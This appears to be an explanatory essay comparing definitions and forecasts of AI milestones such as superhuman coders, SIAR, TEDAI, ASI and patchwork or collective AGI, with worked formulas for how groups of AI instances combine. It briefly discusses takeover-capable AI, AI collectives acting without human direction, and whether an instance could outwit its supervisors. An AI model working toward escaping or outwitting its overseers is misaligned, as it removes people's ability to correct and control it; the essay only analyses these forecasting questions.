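The rule for SIAR and ASI requires a scale on which a gap in skill can be doubled. A ranking isn't enough, since it gives people's order but not the distance between them. Suppose a company's median researcher does work worth 1 unit a day and its best does work worth 5. Suppose also that the best is three standard deviations above the median, or roughly one researcher in 740 if skill follows a bell curve.

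| Scale | Best researcher's lead over the median | Lead the AI needs over the best | The AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of work | 4 more | 8 more | 13 units |
| Ratio of output | 5 times | 25 times | 125 units |
| Standard deviations | 3 | 6 | depends on how skill turns into output |

An AI would have to do 2.6 times as much useful work as the best human to be a superintelligent researcher on the first scale, and 25 times as much on the second.

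Kokotajlo and Lifland measure gaps as ratios, so twice the gap means twice the distance on a logarithmic scale of the value of a researcher's labour. They also describe the AI's lead as "2 doublings more" than the best researcher's, which is a slightly different rule. Under that rule, the AI in the example would need 20 times the best researcher's output instead of 25.

The later model uses standard deviations. The AI Futures Project imagines drawing an unlimited number of researchers from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths. A rater finds the AI's percentile among them and converts that into standard deviations above the median. If *s* stands for this number, the rule is:

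s(SIAR) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median human))

The median is defined as zero, so a SIAR always scores three times as high as the best human. In the example it is nine standard deviations above the median, a level that about one researcher in nine billion billion would reach on a bell curve. The two rules agree if the value of labour is lognormal, meaning that each extra standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed this for OpenBrain's staff.

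The rule therefore assumes that the distribution of skill has a measurable shape far beyond anyone who has ever lived, which nobody can check. If human brains have some natural limit, then nobody would be nine standard deviations above the median, even on parallel Earths, and the AI's percentile would be 100. The threshold also depends on the size of the company. If the best researcher is one in 100, a SIAR has to be about 7 standard deviations above the median, but if the best is one in 10,000, it has to be about 11 above. So the same AI might be a superintelligent researcher at a small laboratory but not at a large one whose median researcher is equally good.

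The AI Futures Project tries to remove a similar problem from its definition of ASI by standardising the median professional. Some professions select their members much more strictly than others, which changes the gap between their best and median members. The definition therefore uses the median professional there would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, trained for the job. This makes professions easier to compare, but it also makes the baseline hypothetical.

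### When the forecasters expect them

*AI 2027* sets the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027, which is earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic reported overall medians of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for three professional forecasters from FutureSearch. They considered 2027 one of the most likely single years.

By December 2025 the main milestone was the AC. In the AI Futures Project's post, Lifland gave a median of mid-2032 for the AC, with a 10% chance of it arriving before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving in 2085 or later. He put the chance of getting from AC to ASI within one year at 30% and within three years at 60%. The model's results ranged from a takeoff that lasts months to one that stalls until the company gets more computers. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of the AC.

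The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The December post had given a slightly later date than early 2032 for Lifland's previous median. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason for these changes was that coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected, as measured by METR's time horizon.

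The dates in an August update were slightly earlier again, and the group now also used coding speed-ups and company revenue to estimate when the AC will arrive. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, gave the AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The forecasters clarified that these dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not predictions of what will happen if governments intervene. Some of the forecasters had not made that assumption before, so the new dates are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

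The consultant Ryuta Hamamoto reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) that Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. That milestone is closer to the SAR than to the AC, and the date is only about half a year after Kokotajlo's April median for the AC.

### A pause in skill while the numbers grow

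The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement introduced the group's second big scenario in July 2026, this time as a recommendation. In the plan it favours, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Hamamoto, developers scale AI through the human range from 2030 to 2035 and stop making it more capable once it equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field. Regulators then let them carefully resume in 2040.

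The stopping point is called "top-expert-dominating AI", a level defined by what an individual AI can do. The number of AIs keeps growing during the pause. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe these AIs as like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. If that continued for the five years of the pause, there would be between 32 and 1,024 times as many AIs by 2040, forming a larger workforce than any the world has seen, although each AI would still be at the same capability level.

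A limit on each AI's skill only partly restricts the collective. It would rule out feats that no top expert could manage at any speed. But work that experts can divide up would go faster every year, unless the agreement also limited computing power or the number of instances. A monitor who tracked only whether AIs had passed the top-expert level would see no change from 2035 to 2040.

The same project also describes what happens if nobody slows down. In this Plan D, as Hamamoto reports it, the milestones follow one another within about a year:

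| Date | Milestone | Speed of AI software research, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | AC | 5 times |
| Mid-2030 | SAR | 25 times |
| Late 2030 | TED-AI | 250 times |
| Late 2030 | SIAR | 2,000 times |
| Early 2031 | ASI | 10,000 times |

The multipliers attached to these labels have changed since 2025. The takeoff supplement to *AI 2027* gave a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) a multiplier of 250 and ASI a multiplier of 2,000, but here a SIAR has a multiplier of 2,000. Using the SIAR label from one scenario with the multiplier from the other therefore produces an error of a factor of eight.

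Lifland compares the plans by another span, the time from the AC to "takeover-capable AI". He estimates about one year for Plan D and about six for Plan A. This end point is defined by what AIs could do to the world, and in principle they might reach it through numbers as well as individual skill.

### Staff who work several times faster

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors of *AI 2040*, had earlier proposed a scale based entirely on how useful AI is to the company that builds it. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024), an AI accelerates R&D labour by Y times if, for making more powerful AIs, it is as useful to the company as having its employees run Y times faster. Several conditions go with this:

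- The company may spend as much on running AI assistants as it spends on salaries.
- The comparison is with employees who have only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023.
- The staff have had a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit the AI into their work, and they use it widely. During that time nobody improves the AI through further training or better ways of drawing out its abilities.
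- Work on better chips and other hardware doesn't count.

A "3x AI" makes the staff as useful as if they worked three times as fast, and a "10x AI" as if they worked ten times as fast. The scale measures only labour, and progress in AI also depends on computing power, so a 10x AI doesn't make research ten times as fast. The progress multiplier in the *AI 2027* supplement does include the delays from limited computing power.

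Greenblatt gives a rough calculation for the difference. He assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from software and that a shortage of computing power takes away part of the gain there:

overall speed-up = 2/5 × (1 + (Y − 1) × (1 − loss)) + 3/5

For a 3x AI with a 25% loss, the speed-up is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 times. It is 1.8 times with no loss and 1.4 times with a 50% loss. He expects the loss to grow as labour gets faster, and estimates a speed-up of about 3.2 times for a 10x AI.

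He also guessed what these systems would be like. A 3x AI seems about as smart as a weak junior engineer, but it knows an enormous amount, works very fast and occasionally does something very stupid. A 10x AI seems as smart as the median engineer at a top AI company. He then placed both on Ngo's scale, which compares AIs with experts who have a fixed time for each task. He rated the 3x AI as roughly a 4-hour AGI and the 10x AI as roughly a 2-day AGI, with a question mark on each.

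The definition doesn't require an individual AI to have any particular intelligence, although these descriptions make the levels sound like grades for individuals. The company can spend a sum equal to its salaries however it likes, so a 10x AI might be a few expensive instances with excellent judgement or a huge number of cheap ones that write and test code all night. The difference hardly matters for forecasting how fast the next model will arrive, but it matters a lot for judging whether a single instance could outwit its supervisors.

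Above 10x, Greenblatt switches to grading individual ability. A TEDAI strictly dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is at least twice as fast, and costs at most five times as much. The experts may use only AI from before 2023, since they could otherwise hand the task to the AI they are being compared with. The next level is "very generally superhuman" AIs, about which he thinks it is hard to say much. He later wished he had added the SAR as a separate level, probably below TEDAI.

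A commenter objected to the acceleration measure because companies already train their models using other AIs to generate data or grade answers. Without those AIs, staff who thought twice as fast might still be unable to build a comparable reasoning model. Under this measure, an ordinary model such as GPT-4.1 would then already count as more than a 2x AI, even if it did very little of the employees' work.

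Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The commenter pointed out that the new version could fail in the opposite direction. An AI that is mediocre at normal staff work but can mass-produce excellent training environments for the next AI might start an explosion in AI progress while scoring below 2x. One suggested fix was to count an AI as reaching the level if it either doubles the ordinary labour or makes overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast.

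I think the objection is serious.

The scale is based on what the company would do without AI, which gets harder to estimate as more of the work exists only because AI can do it.

A strict reading of TEDAI raises a different problem, because many jobs depend on detailed local experience, such as an engineer's knowledge of one particular chip factory. An AI that had overtaken people at nearly everything important might still need a month of instruction before it could take over that engineer's job, so it wouldn't yet dominate the engineer. Greenblatt has since explained that he sets aside such narrow experience. The AI Futures Project's test allows three months of preparation, which addresses much the same problem. Jaggedness also makes TEDAI a late milestone, because an AI that has only just caught up with experts at its weakest tasks will probably be far ahead of them at most others.

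### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model defines its milestones by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, rather than by named kinds of AI. It measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their work, and could make them within a year if they prioritised doing so. One critic thought a year was too long to allow for these changes, since the milestones might be only months apart.

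Automating a given share of the economy takes enough copies of an AI as well as enough skill. If cognitive tasks occupied a billion people and one instance did the work of ten, automating 20% of those tasks would take 20 million instances. If the world had chips for only 2 million instances, an AI with all the necessary skills could automate just 2%. Reaching 20% would require more chips or software that runs each instance on fewer of them.

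According to the AI Futures Project, the model forecasts the gap in effective compute between the two percentages. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As AIs take over more software and hardware research tasks, they speed up progress across the rest of the gap. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the median forecast is the late 2020s or early 2030s.

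The percentage of tasks automated is a good measure for jagged systems, because an AI that is superb at some tasks and useless at others gets a score in between. But it doesn't measure how far an AI exceeds the level needed to automate a task. An AI that can just about replace a mathematician and one that can prove what no mathematician could both automate the same task, so the scale doesn't distinguish AI that just reaches 100% from AI far beyond it.

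Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, uses a span that continues past human level. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, his "superhuman gap" runs from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than a year, 50% that it lasts less than four years and 75% that it lasts less than ten. The end point depends on the best available AI in each field, so a physics AI and a music AI can both count towards the 90%. It doesn't require a single AI that can do everything or a group of AIs that can work together.

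### What each milestone rates

| Milestone | What it rates | Condition on numbers, speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| SC (April 2025) | a workforce of copies | 30 agents per human researcher, each 30 times as fast as the best coder, on 5% of the company's compute |
| SAR and SIAR (April 2025) | a workforce of copies, with a minimum skill for its members | 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed |
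| ASI (April 2025) | one AI's skill, against the best individual professionals | none beyond a loose comparison with the SAR |
| AC (December 2025) | a workforce of copies | output of the present coding staff, on 5% of compute |
| SAR and SIAR (December 2025) | research taste, plus a coding workforce | 1% of compute for research taste and 5% for coding |
| TED-AI (December 2025) | one AI's skill, plus a workforce of copies | enough instances for any 10% of the jobs, on half of US AI compute |
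| ASI (December 2025) | one AI's skill, against the best individual humans | resources of a large technology company |
| 3x and 10x AIs | the effect on a company's labour | spending on AI equal to salaries |
| TEDAI (Greenblatt) | one AI's skill | at least twice as fast as experts, at no more than five times the cost |
| Full automation of AI R&D (Planned Obsolescence) | the effect on a company | progress slows by less than 25% without the technical staff |
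| 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks | what all AIs could do in the economy | enough copies for that share of the work |
| End of the superhuman gap | the best AI in each field | none |

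## How has the capability of a collective been defined?

Several of the forecasters' milestones measure a workforce of AIs by the staff it could replace at one company. Other definitions compare AI with a group of people across nearly all intellectual work. The group might be ten colleagues, a research field or all of humanity, and what such a group could achieve is harder to determine than what one expert can do.

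### Everyone alive, for a year

Ngo's definition of t-AGI compares an AI with individual experts who get time t. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he extended it to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. For example, a (1 month, 10)-AGI would write better software than any ten people could together in a month.

Ngo added the second number to describe AI beyond human level. He expected the first AI that matches experts at hundred-hour tasks to be far better than any human at one-hour tasks, and t alone can't measure how much better. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat everyone alive working together for a year.

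The two numbers don't give a single ranking of all AIs. In a day, a thousand people can label a huge number of photographs, but they can't learn an unfamiliar machine as well as one engineer can in a year. So an AI might beat the thousand people and lose to the engineer, or the reverse. One level is clearly higher than another only if at least one of its numbers is larger and neither is smaller.

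"Any group" is also a strict standard when n is small. For n = 10, it includes the ten people in the world best suited to the task, who are much harder to beat than ten people picked at random. For n = 8 billion, the wording makes little difference because there is practically only one possible group.

A commenter objected that eight billion people can't in practice collaborate on one task for a year, and asked how anyone should measure that. Nobody in the discussion answered. The objection is a good one because adding people can make the result worse. If eight billion people had to write one novel together, they would probably spend the year disagreeing, and an AI could outperform them by writing a mediocre one.

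The definition makes more sense if all eight billion people are available for a task but don't all have to take part. An AI that was superintelligent at writing novels would then have to beat the best book that anyone alive could write in a year, while one that was superintelligent at checking contracts would have to outperform everyone working at once. This reading removes the absurd cases, but it requires a degree of coordination that humanity has never shown.

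### A research field, for ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller and better organised comparison group. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. Shane Legg co-wrote both this paper and the Levels of AGI paper, in which a superintelligence only has to outperform every individual. Readers who know both papers have to check which threshold "ASI" refers to.

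Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform a large group of experts at virtually everything so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives precisely. They allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. If an ASI only had to outperform one expert, a rater who saw a million instances jointly do so would have to decide whether they were one superintelligence or a million ordinary AIs. Under the higher threshold, the rater only needs to know whether the whole system outperforms the group.

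The company with 100,000 fast, good professionals would fail this test. It checks contracts faster than any law firm, but a group of top experts could solve problems beyond all its instances. The difficulty returns at the AGI level, because the paper describes an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human. If a hundred weak AIs reached that level only by working together, a rater would still have to decide whether to count them as one AGI.

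Genewein and colleagues define a collective's capability as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. The group can recruit from the entire human population. This definition also deals with the problem of the quarrelling novelists, because a crowd can never do worse than its best member.

The threshold for ASI is illustrated with a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and culture (such as textbooks) of 2010. The group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform such groups and do the same tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

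Like Bostrom's baselines, this one has a fixed date so that it doesn't rise as tools improve. Without a date, people could in the extreme case meet any challenge by inventing an ASI and asking it for the answer, so no AI could outperform them. Genewein and colleagues judge that their 2010 experts could not build an ASI within ten years. There is some historical support for this, since the real AI researchers of the 2010s did not build one, even though their tools improved throughout the decade.

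However, a fixed date could let an AI count as an ASI without being far ahead of the people around it, because a well-run company in 2040, using the software of its time, might outperform a 2010 research field at many tasks. The illustration also leaves open whether the AI may use newer tools and knowledge than its human rivals. If it may, some of its advantage comes from being built later.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would be an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. Chess programs have probably reached this point, because a grandmaster's suggestions can hardly improve their moves. This definition needs no technology date, since the people on the team can use the AI itself.

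They rejected it for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people might still add something useful to an AI long after it had overtaken every group of unaided experts. It could also mislead people into thinking that humans would have no role left. Even if humans could add nothing to the AI's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

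Multiplying the number of people by the time they get gives a rough comparison between this threshold and Ngo's. The calculation uses 50,000 for "tens of thousands".

| | (1 year, 8 billion) | *From AGI to ASI* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 billion, of every age and skill | 50,000 experts |
| Time they get | 1 year | 10 years |
| Total work | 8 billion person-years | 500,000 person-years |
| Time the AI gets | no limit | about 1 year |

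Ngo's threshold involves 16,000 times as much human work. The ratio would be 40,000 if the research field had 20,000 members and about 9,000 if it had 90,000.

The gap narrows for work that few people can do. If one person in a thousand is an expert at the task, humanity can supply 8 million expert-years in a year, only 16 times what the research field supplies in ten years. If just 10,000 people in the world understand the subject, humanity can supply 10,000 expert-years, a fiftieth of what the field supplies in ten years. The other billions could help with routine work, but few of them could become experts within the year.

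The ten years also allow more steps that depend on earlier results. If each experiment takes a year and its design depends on the result of the last one, the research field can do ten in a row, while all of humanity can finish only one in one year. Ngo thinks people can nearly always divide projects of more than a year into shorter parts, and if he is right, this difference matters little. But if many important problems require long sequences of dependent steps, an AI could beat a year of humanity's work and still fall short of what one field learns in a decade.

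### The work of an organisation

OpenAI used an organisation as the top grade of a scale that it showed its staff in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording from a document that Bloomberg had reproduced, and PYMNTS adds some detail from Bloomberg's report:

1. **Chatbots** converse in ordinary language.
2. **Reasoners** solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
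3. **Agents** take actions, and can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. **Innovators** help with invention or develop innovations themselves.
5. **Organizations** do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at level 1 at the time and thought it was approaching level 2. Later that month, it posted on X that the levels were a work in progress (Fanatical Futurist, *AI and intelligence*, 2024). AGI was not one of the five levels, although OpenAI's mission is to build it safely. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was, given that OpenAI defines it as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

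A common-sense criticism is that the top of this scale already describes superintelligence. An AI that makes discoveries no human could make would be a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and one that outperforms every large organisation might be a collective superintelligence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had linked the two ideas a year earlier, when it envisaged AI systems that exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

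The wording of level 5 doesn't require superintelligence. An AI that ran a three-person letting agency would be doing the work of an organisation, but it wouldn't need to be superintelligent. Even matching a large corporation wouldn't meet Bostrom's threshold, because he requires a collective to vastly outperform existing organisations. Level 5 is defined too vaguely to tell which of these systems it covers.

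The order of the levels is also doubtful. The letting agency doesn't need staff with doctorates or invent anything, so its AI could reach level 5 without passing through levels 2 and 4. The five levels describe different kinds of work, which a system could learn in several orders.

OpenAI seems to have switched to other measures, though it may still use the levels internally. In September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether the new model met the definition.

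OpenAI had already discussed superintelligence in a policy paper, which it introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper describes progress by the length of the tasks that AI can handle, which has grown from minutes to hours. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest people "even when AI assists them".

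How hard this threshold is to reach depends on which AI the smartest humans can use. If they can use the system they are competing with, it has to outperform a team of itself and those humans, so their help would have to make it worse. That is even more demanding than human obsolescence. If they can use only an older model, the threshold is far lower. Greenblatt avoids this ambiguity in his definition of TEDAI by allowing the experts only AI from before 2023.

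In November 2026, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity is a property of the model, so it stays the same whether a company runs one instance or a million. It may be a useful measure of individual ability, but it can't show whether the instances could do the work of an organisation together.

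### The best expert in every field

The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses the term AGI for a system near the top of most other scales. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and that can learn new skills and transfer its abilities to new domains. No human meets this definition, and Aguirre likens such a system to the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts. He asks readers to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of as a single, tireless worker.

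Experts' abilities can be combined in one mind or in a group. One mind with the knowledge of a heart surgeon and an engineer might notice a connection that the two people would miss, because neither knows the other's field. But the two people can do different jobs in different places at the same time. Aguirre's definition concerns range and skill, so it is close to the definition of top-expert-dominating AI in the takeoff forecasts.

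His example of a research hospital also assumes many instances. In it, a full AGI analyses all the incoming patient data, designs treatments, manages clinical trials and draws up the staff rota, and could do so for several hospitals at once. A single instance would have to be extraordinarily fast to do all this. A large group of instances could do it more easily, but then the example would show the capability of a workforce rather than of a single instance.

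Aguirre defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms collective human expertise across all domains. The advantage can be in generality, quality, speed or some other measure, so speed alone might be enough. For example, an AI that gave the same answers as the world's experts in a thousandth of the time could qualify. At a minimum, he pictures many very well-coordinated AGIs, each much more capable than the top human experts and running at 100 times human speed.

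Aguirre's labels differ from those of Genewein and colleagues. If a system only matches experts across a broad set of tasks, they would place it between AGI and ASI, and they consider it arguably a form of superintelligence. Aguirre would call the same system a full AGI if it performed nearly all tasks at the level of top experts. So two people could agree on what an AI can do but disagree on whether it has passed AGI.

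### General ability across a network

A collective can also meet a much lower standard, human-level ability, by pooling its members' skills. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They argue that it may first appear as a *patchwork AGI*, a network of agents that each fall short of this standard but have complementary skills. They expect economic pressure to favor such networks, because businesses often prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general-purpose model.

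Their example is a financial report that is too much for any one agent. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, C extracts the revenue and income figures from them, and D writes and runs code to find the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

Tomašev and colleagues count a network of agents as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, and does so across enough cognitive domains to be general. The first condition excludes a network in which one member could have done everything, and the second excludes, for example, four agents that can only write a financial report together. They don't specify how many domains are enough, a gap shared by most definitions of AGI for single systems.

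A rater would also have to decide where the network ends, since agents might hire each other through online markets without any central coordinator. If every agent that can be reached online is a member, the rating covers all the AI services in the world, but a narrower boundary might leave out the only agent that can read medical scans. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information, which would give the rater one possible boundary. They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can solve and how fast new collaborations produce new abilities.

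"Distributional AGI Safety" argues that a patchwork AGI would probably not have a clear moment of arrival. Skills could accumulate gradually in the network, or a better coordinating program could suddenly let existing agents do far more together. In the second case, the collective would move up a level even though no individual agent had improved.

Some members of the network could be human. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this arguably makes the idea trivial, since AI with people to fill its gaps can already do almost anything. They would still count a mixed network as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the AIs alone set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people do only narrow specialist or physical jobs. For example, a network that runs an insurance business and pays someone to photograph a damaged roof could qualify, unless a human board chose its goals.

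### One or many, on each side

These definitions differ on whether the AI side is one system or many, whether the human side is one person or many, and whether the AI has to keep to the same time or cost as the people.

| Definition | AI side | Human side | Limit on the AI's time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t,n)-AGI | one or many | any n people | none |
| ASI (*From AGI to ASI*) | one or many | tens of thousands of experts | about a tenth of the experts' time |
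| OpenAI's level 5 | not specified | an organisation of unspecified size | none |
| Superintelligence (OpenAI, 2026) | not specified | the smartest humans, with AI to help them | none |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | one system | the best expert in each field | none |
| Superintelligence (Aguirre) | one system, possibly made of many AGIs | collective human expertise | none, but speed can count as an advantage |
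| Patchwork AGI | many agents | the tasks people routinely perform | none |

It can be hard even to say whether a system is one AI or many. In an earlier essay, *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo distinguished three cases. The first is a single AGI with several modules that developers train together as one system. The second is a set of specialised AI services that pass work between them, much like the agents in the financial example. Ngo reserved the term "collective AGI" for the third, a group whose members are each generally intelligent and can swap roles, as people can.

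A commenter on the essay doubted that there was a sharp line between one AI and several. One test they suggested was to cut all the cables between two sets of computers and see whether both halves still work towards goals. The hypothetical company's 100,000 instances would count as many AIs because any of them can carry on alone, whereas the halves of one neural network would probably stop working. An instance that starts a helper for ten seconds and then shuts it down is harder to classify, and many real systems do something like this.

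A collective's rating can depend entirely on the limits set on time or cost. Ngo's scale limits only the humans' time, so a collective that took five years and a billion dollars to beat ten programmers who had a month would still be a (1 month, 10)-AGI at programming. Such a collective would not speed up a takeoff. Ngo expected the AI's costs to be negligible in most cases, but that assumption is most likely to fail for a large collective.

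One participant in the discussion of his scale proposed adding two numbers for the AI side, its electrical power in watts and the time it takes. Another preferred to count computing operations, since not all the electricity goes into computation. The choice of measure greatly affects the comparison. Ten human bodies run on roughly 1,000 watts, enough to power about one large AI chip. But if the ten people are programmers who cost $15,000 each for the month, and a chip rents for $4 an hour, the money spent on the programmers would rent about 50 chips running day and night.

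A collective's rating at equal cost can also rise while its members stay the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through better chips, more spending and more efficient software. If that growth continued for ten years, ten billion AI instances could run for every one that can run today, which is more than one for each person in Ngo's comparison.

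## How does a group's capability depend on its members?

If ten billion times as many AI instances were running as today, their combined output would depend on how each task combines their work. For example, a group can open a safe as soon as one instance finds the combination, but a bridge the group designs may fall down if one calculation out of thousands is wrong. A few simple formulas cover most of the cases in between. Each calculates a group's output from the number and skill of its members, and relies on an assumption that often fails for real groups.

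### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A group that makes n attempts succeeds if any of them works:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of thirty independent attempts will succeed about 96% of the time. Thirty copies of a weak programmer can therefore be nearly as reliable as one excellent programmer, as long as good tests identify a program that works.

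The formula assumes that attempts fail independently, but copies of one model often fail on the same problems. A 10% success rate might mean that the model has a one-in-ten chance on every problem. It might also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case thirty attempts still solve a tenth. In an intermediate case, the model has a one-in-five chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others. Thirty attempts then raise its score to about 50%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

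If 30 copies of an AI each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the group ends up with about three right answers and 27 wrong ones. Without a checker, if it picks one at random, it is right 10% of the time, the same as a single copy. An imperfect checker helps more with easy problems than with hard ones. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. When one attempt in ten is right, 69% of the answers that pass are right, but when one attempt in a thousand is right, only 2% are. So a large group of AIs can take on very hard problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, but the same approach would help little with business plans.

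### Majority votes

If nobody can check the answers, the members can vote. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how often the majority is right on a yes-or-no question when each of n voters is right with probability p:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. If p = 0.4, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, because voting amplifies whatever the members tend to believe.

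Independence matters even more here. Imagine a test in which half the questions are easy, so that each copy gets them right 90% of the time, and half contain a trap, so that each copy gets them right 30% of the time. One copy scores 60% on average. A vote of 101 copies gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong, so it scores 50%, which is worse than one copy on its own. (Voting can also beat the formula. If a question has many possible answers and the wrong votes scatter, the right answer may win with 30% of the vote.)

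Groups that estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a building, can average their members' guesses. A standard statistical result gives the number of independent guessers that would be equally accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between any two members' errors is 0.1, a group of 10,000 copies is only about as accurate as ten independent guessers, and so is a group of a million.

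### Work that has to wait its turn

Most large jobs contain some work that many people can share and some that has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from N workers who can share a fraction f of the work:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/N)

If workers can divide 90% of a task among themselves, 1,000 of them finish it 9.9 times as fast as one. A hundred thousand would finish just under 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as ever. Faster workers shorten that part too, so 1,000 workers each running at ten times normal speed would finish 99 times as fast as one ordinary worker.

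*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the same formula to science, replacing the number of workers with the factor by which AI speeds up part of the work. If AI does 40% of a project 90 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.65 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks in fixed proportions, but people change what they do when part of their work becomes cheap. METR (2026) uses a more forgiving formula for the effect of AI on researchers, known to economists as Cobb-Douglas, which lets extra code make up for some of the shortage of everything else:

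gain in research output = M^β

M is how many times as much code the researchers produce, and β is the share of their time that coding takes. If coding takes half their time, eight times as much code gives 2.83 times the research under Cobb-Douglas and 1.78 times under Amdahl's law. The difference grows with M. A thousand times as much code gives 32 times the research under Cobb-Douglas, but under Amdahl's law no amount of code can more than double the research.

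The strength of the bottlenecks determines which formula is more accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2026) treats bottleneck strength as one of three factors that determine how much AI speeds up a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that nobody has data on how strongly the hard-to-automate tasks would hold back AI research.

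In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better coding matters less as an AI project runs short of computing power for experiments. But Lifland thinks that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse add that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments. Both arguments suggest that some bottlenecks would ease as AI labour became more abundant, though neither shows by how much.

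### Ten thousand researchers

Researchers can get in each other's way even when they all start at once. If two teams find the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Takeoff models usually represent this with an exponent, λ:

effective researchers = N^λ

With λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies count as 100. Each hundredfold increase in copies gives only a tenfold increase in progress. The exponent doesn't apply to speed, so a single copy that ran 100 times as fast would match all 10,000.

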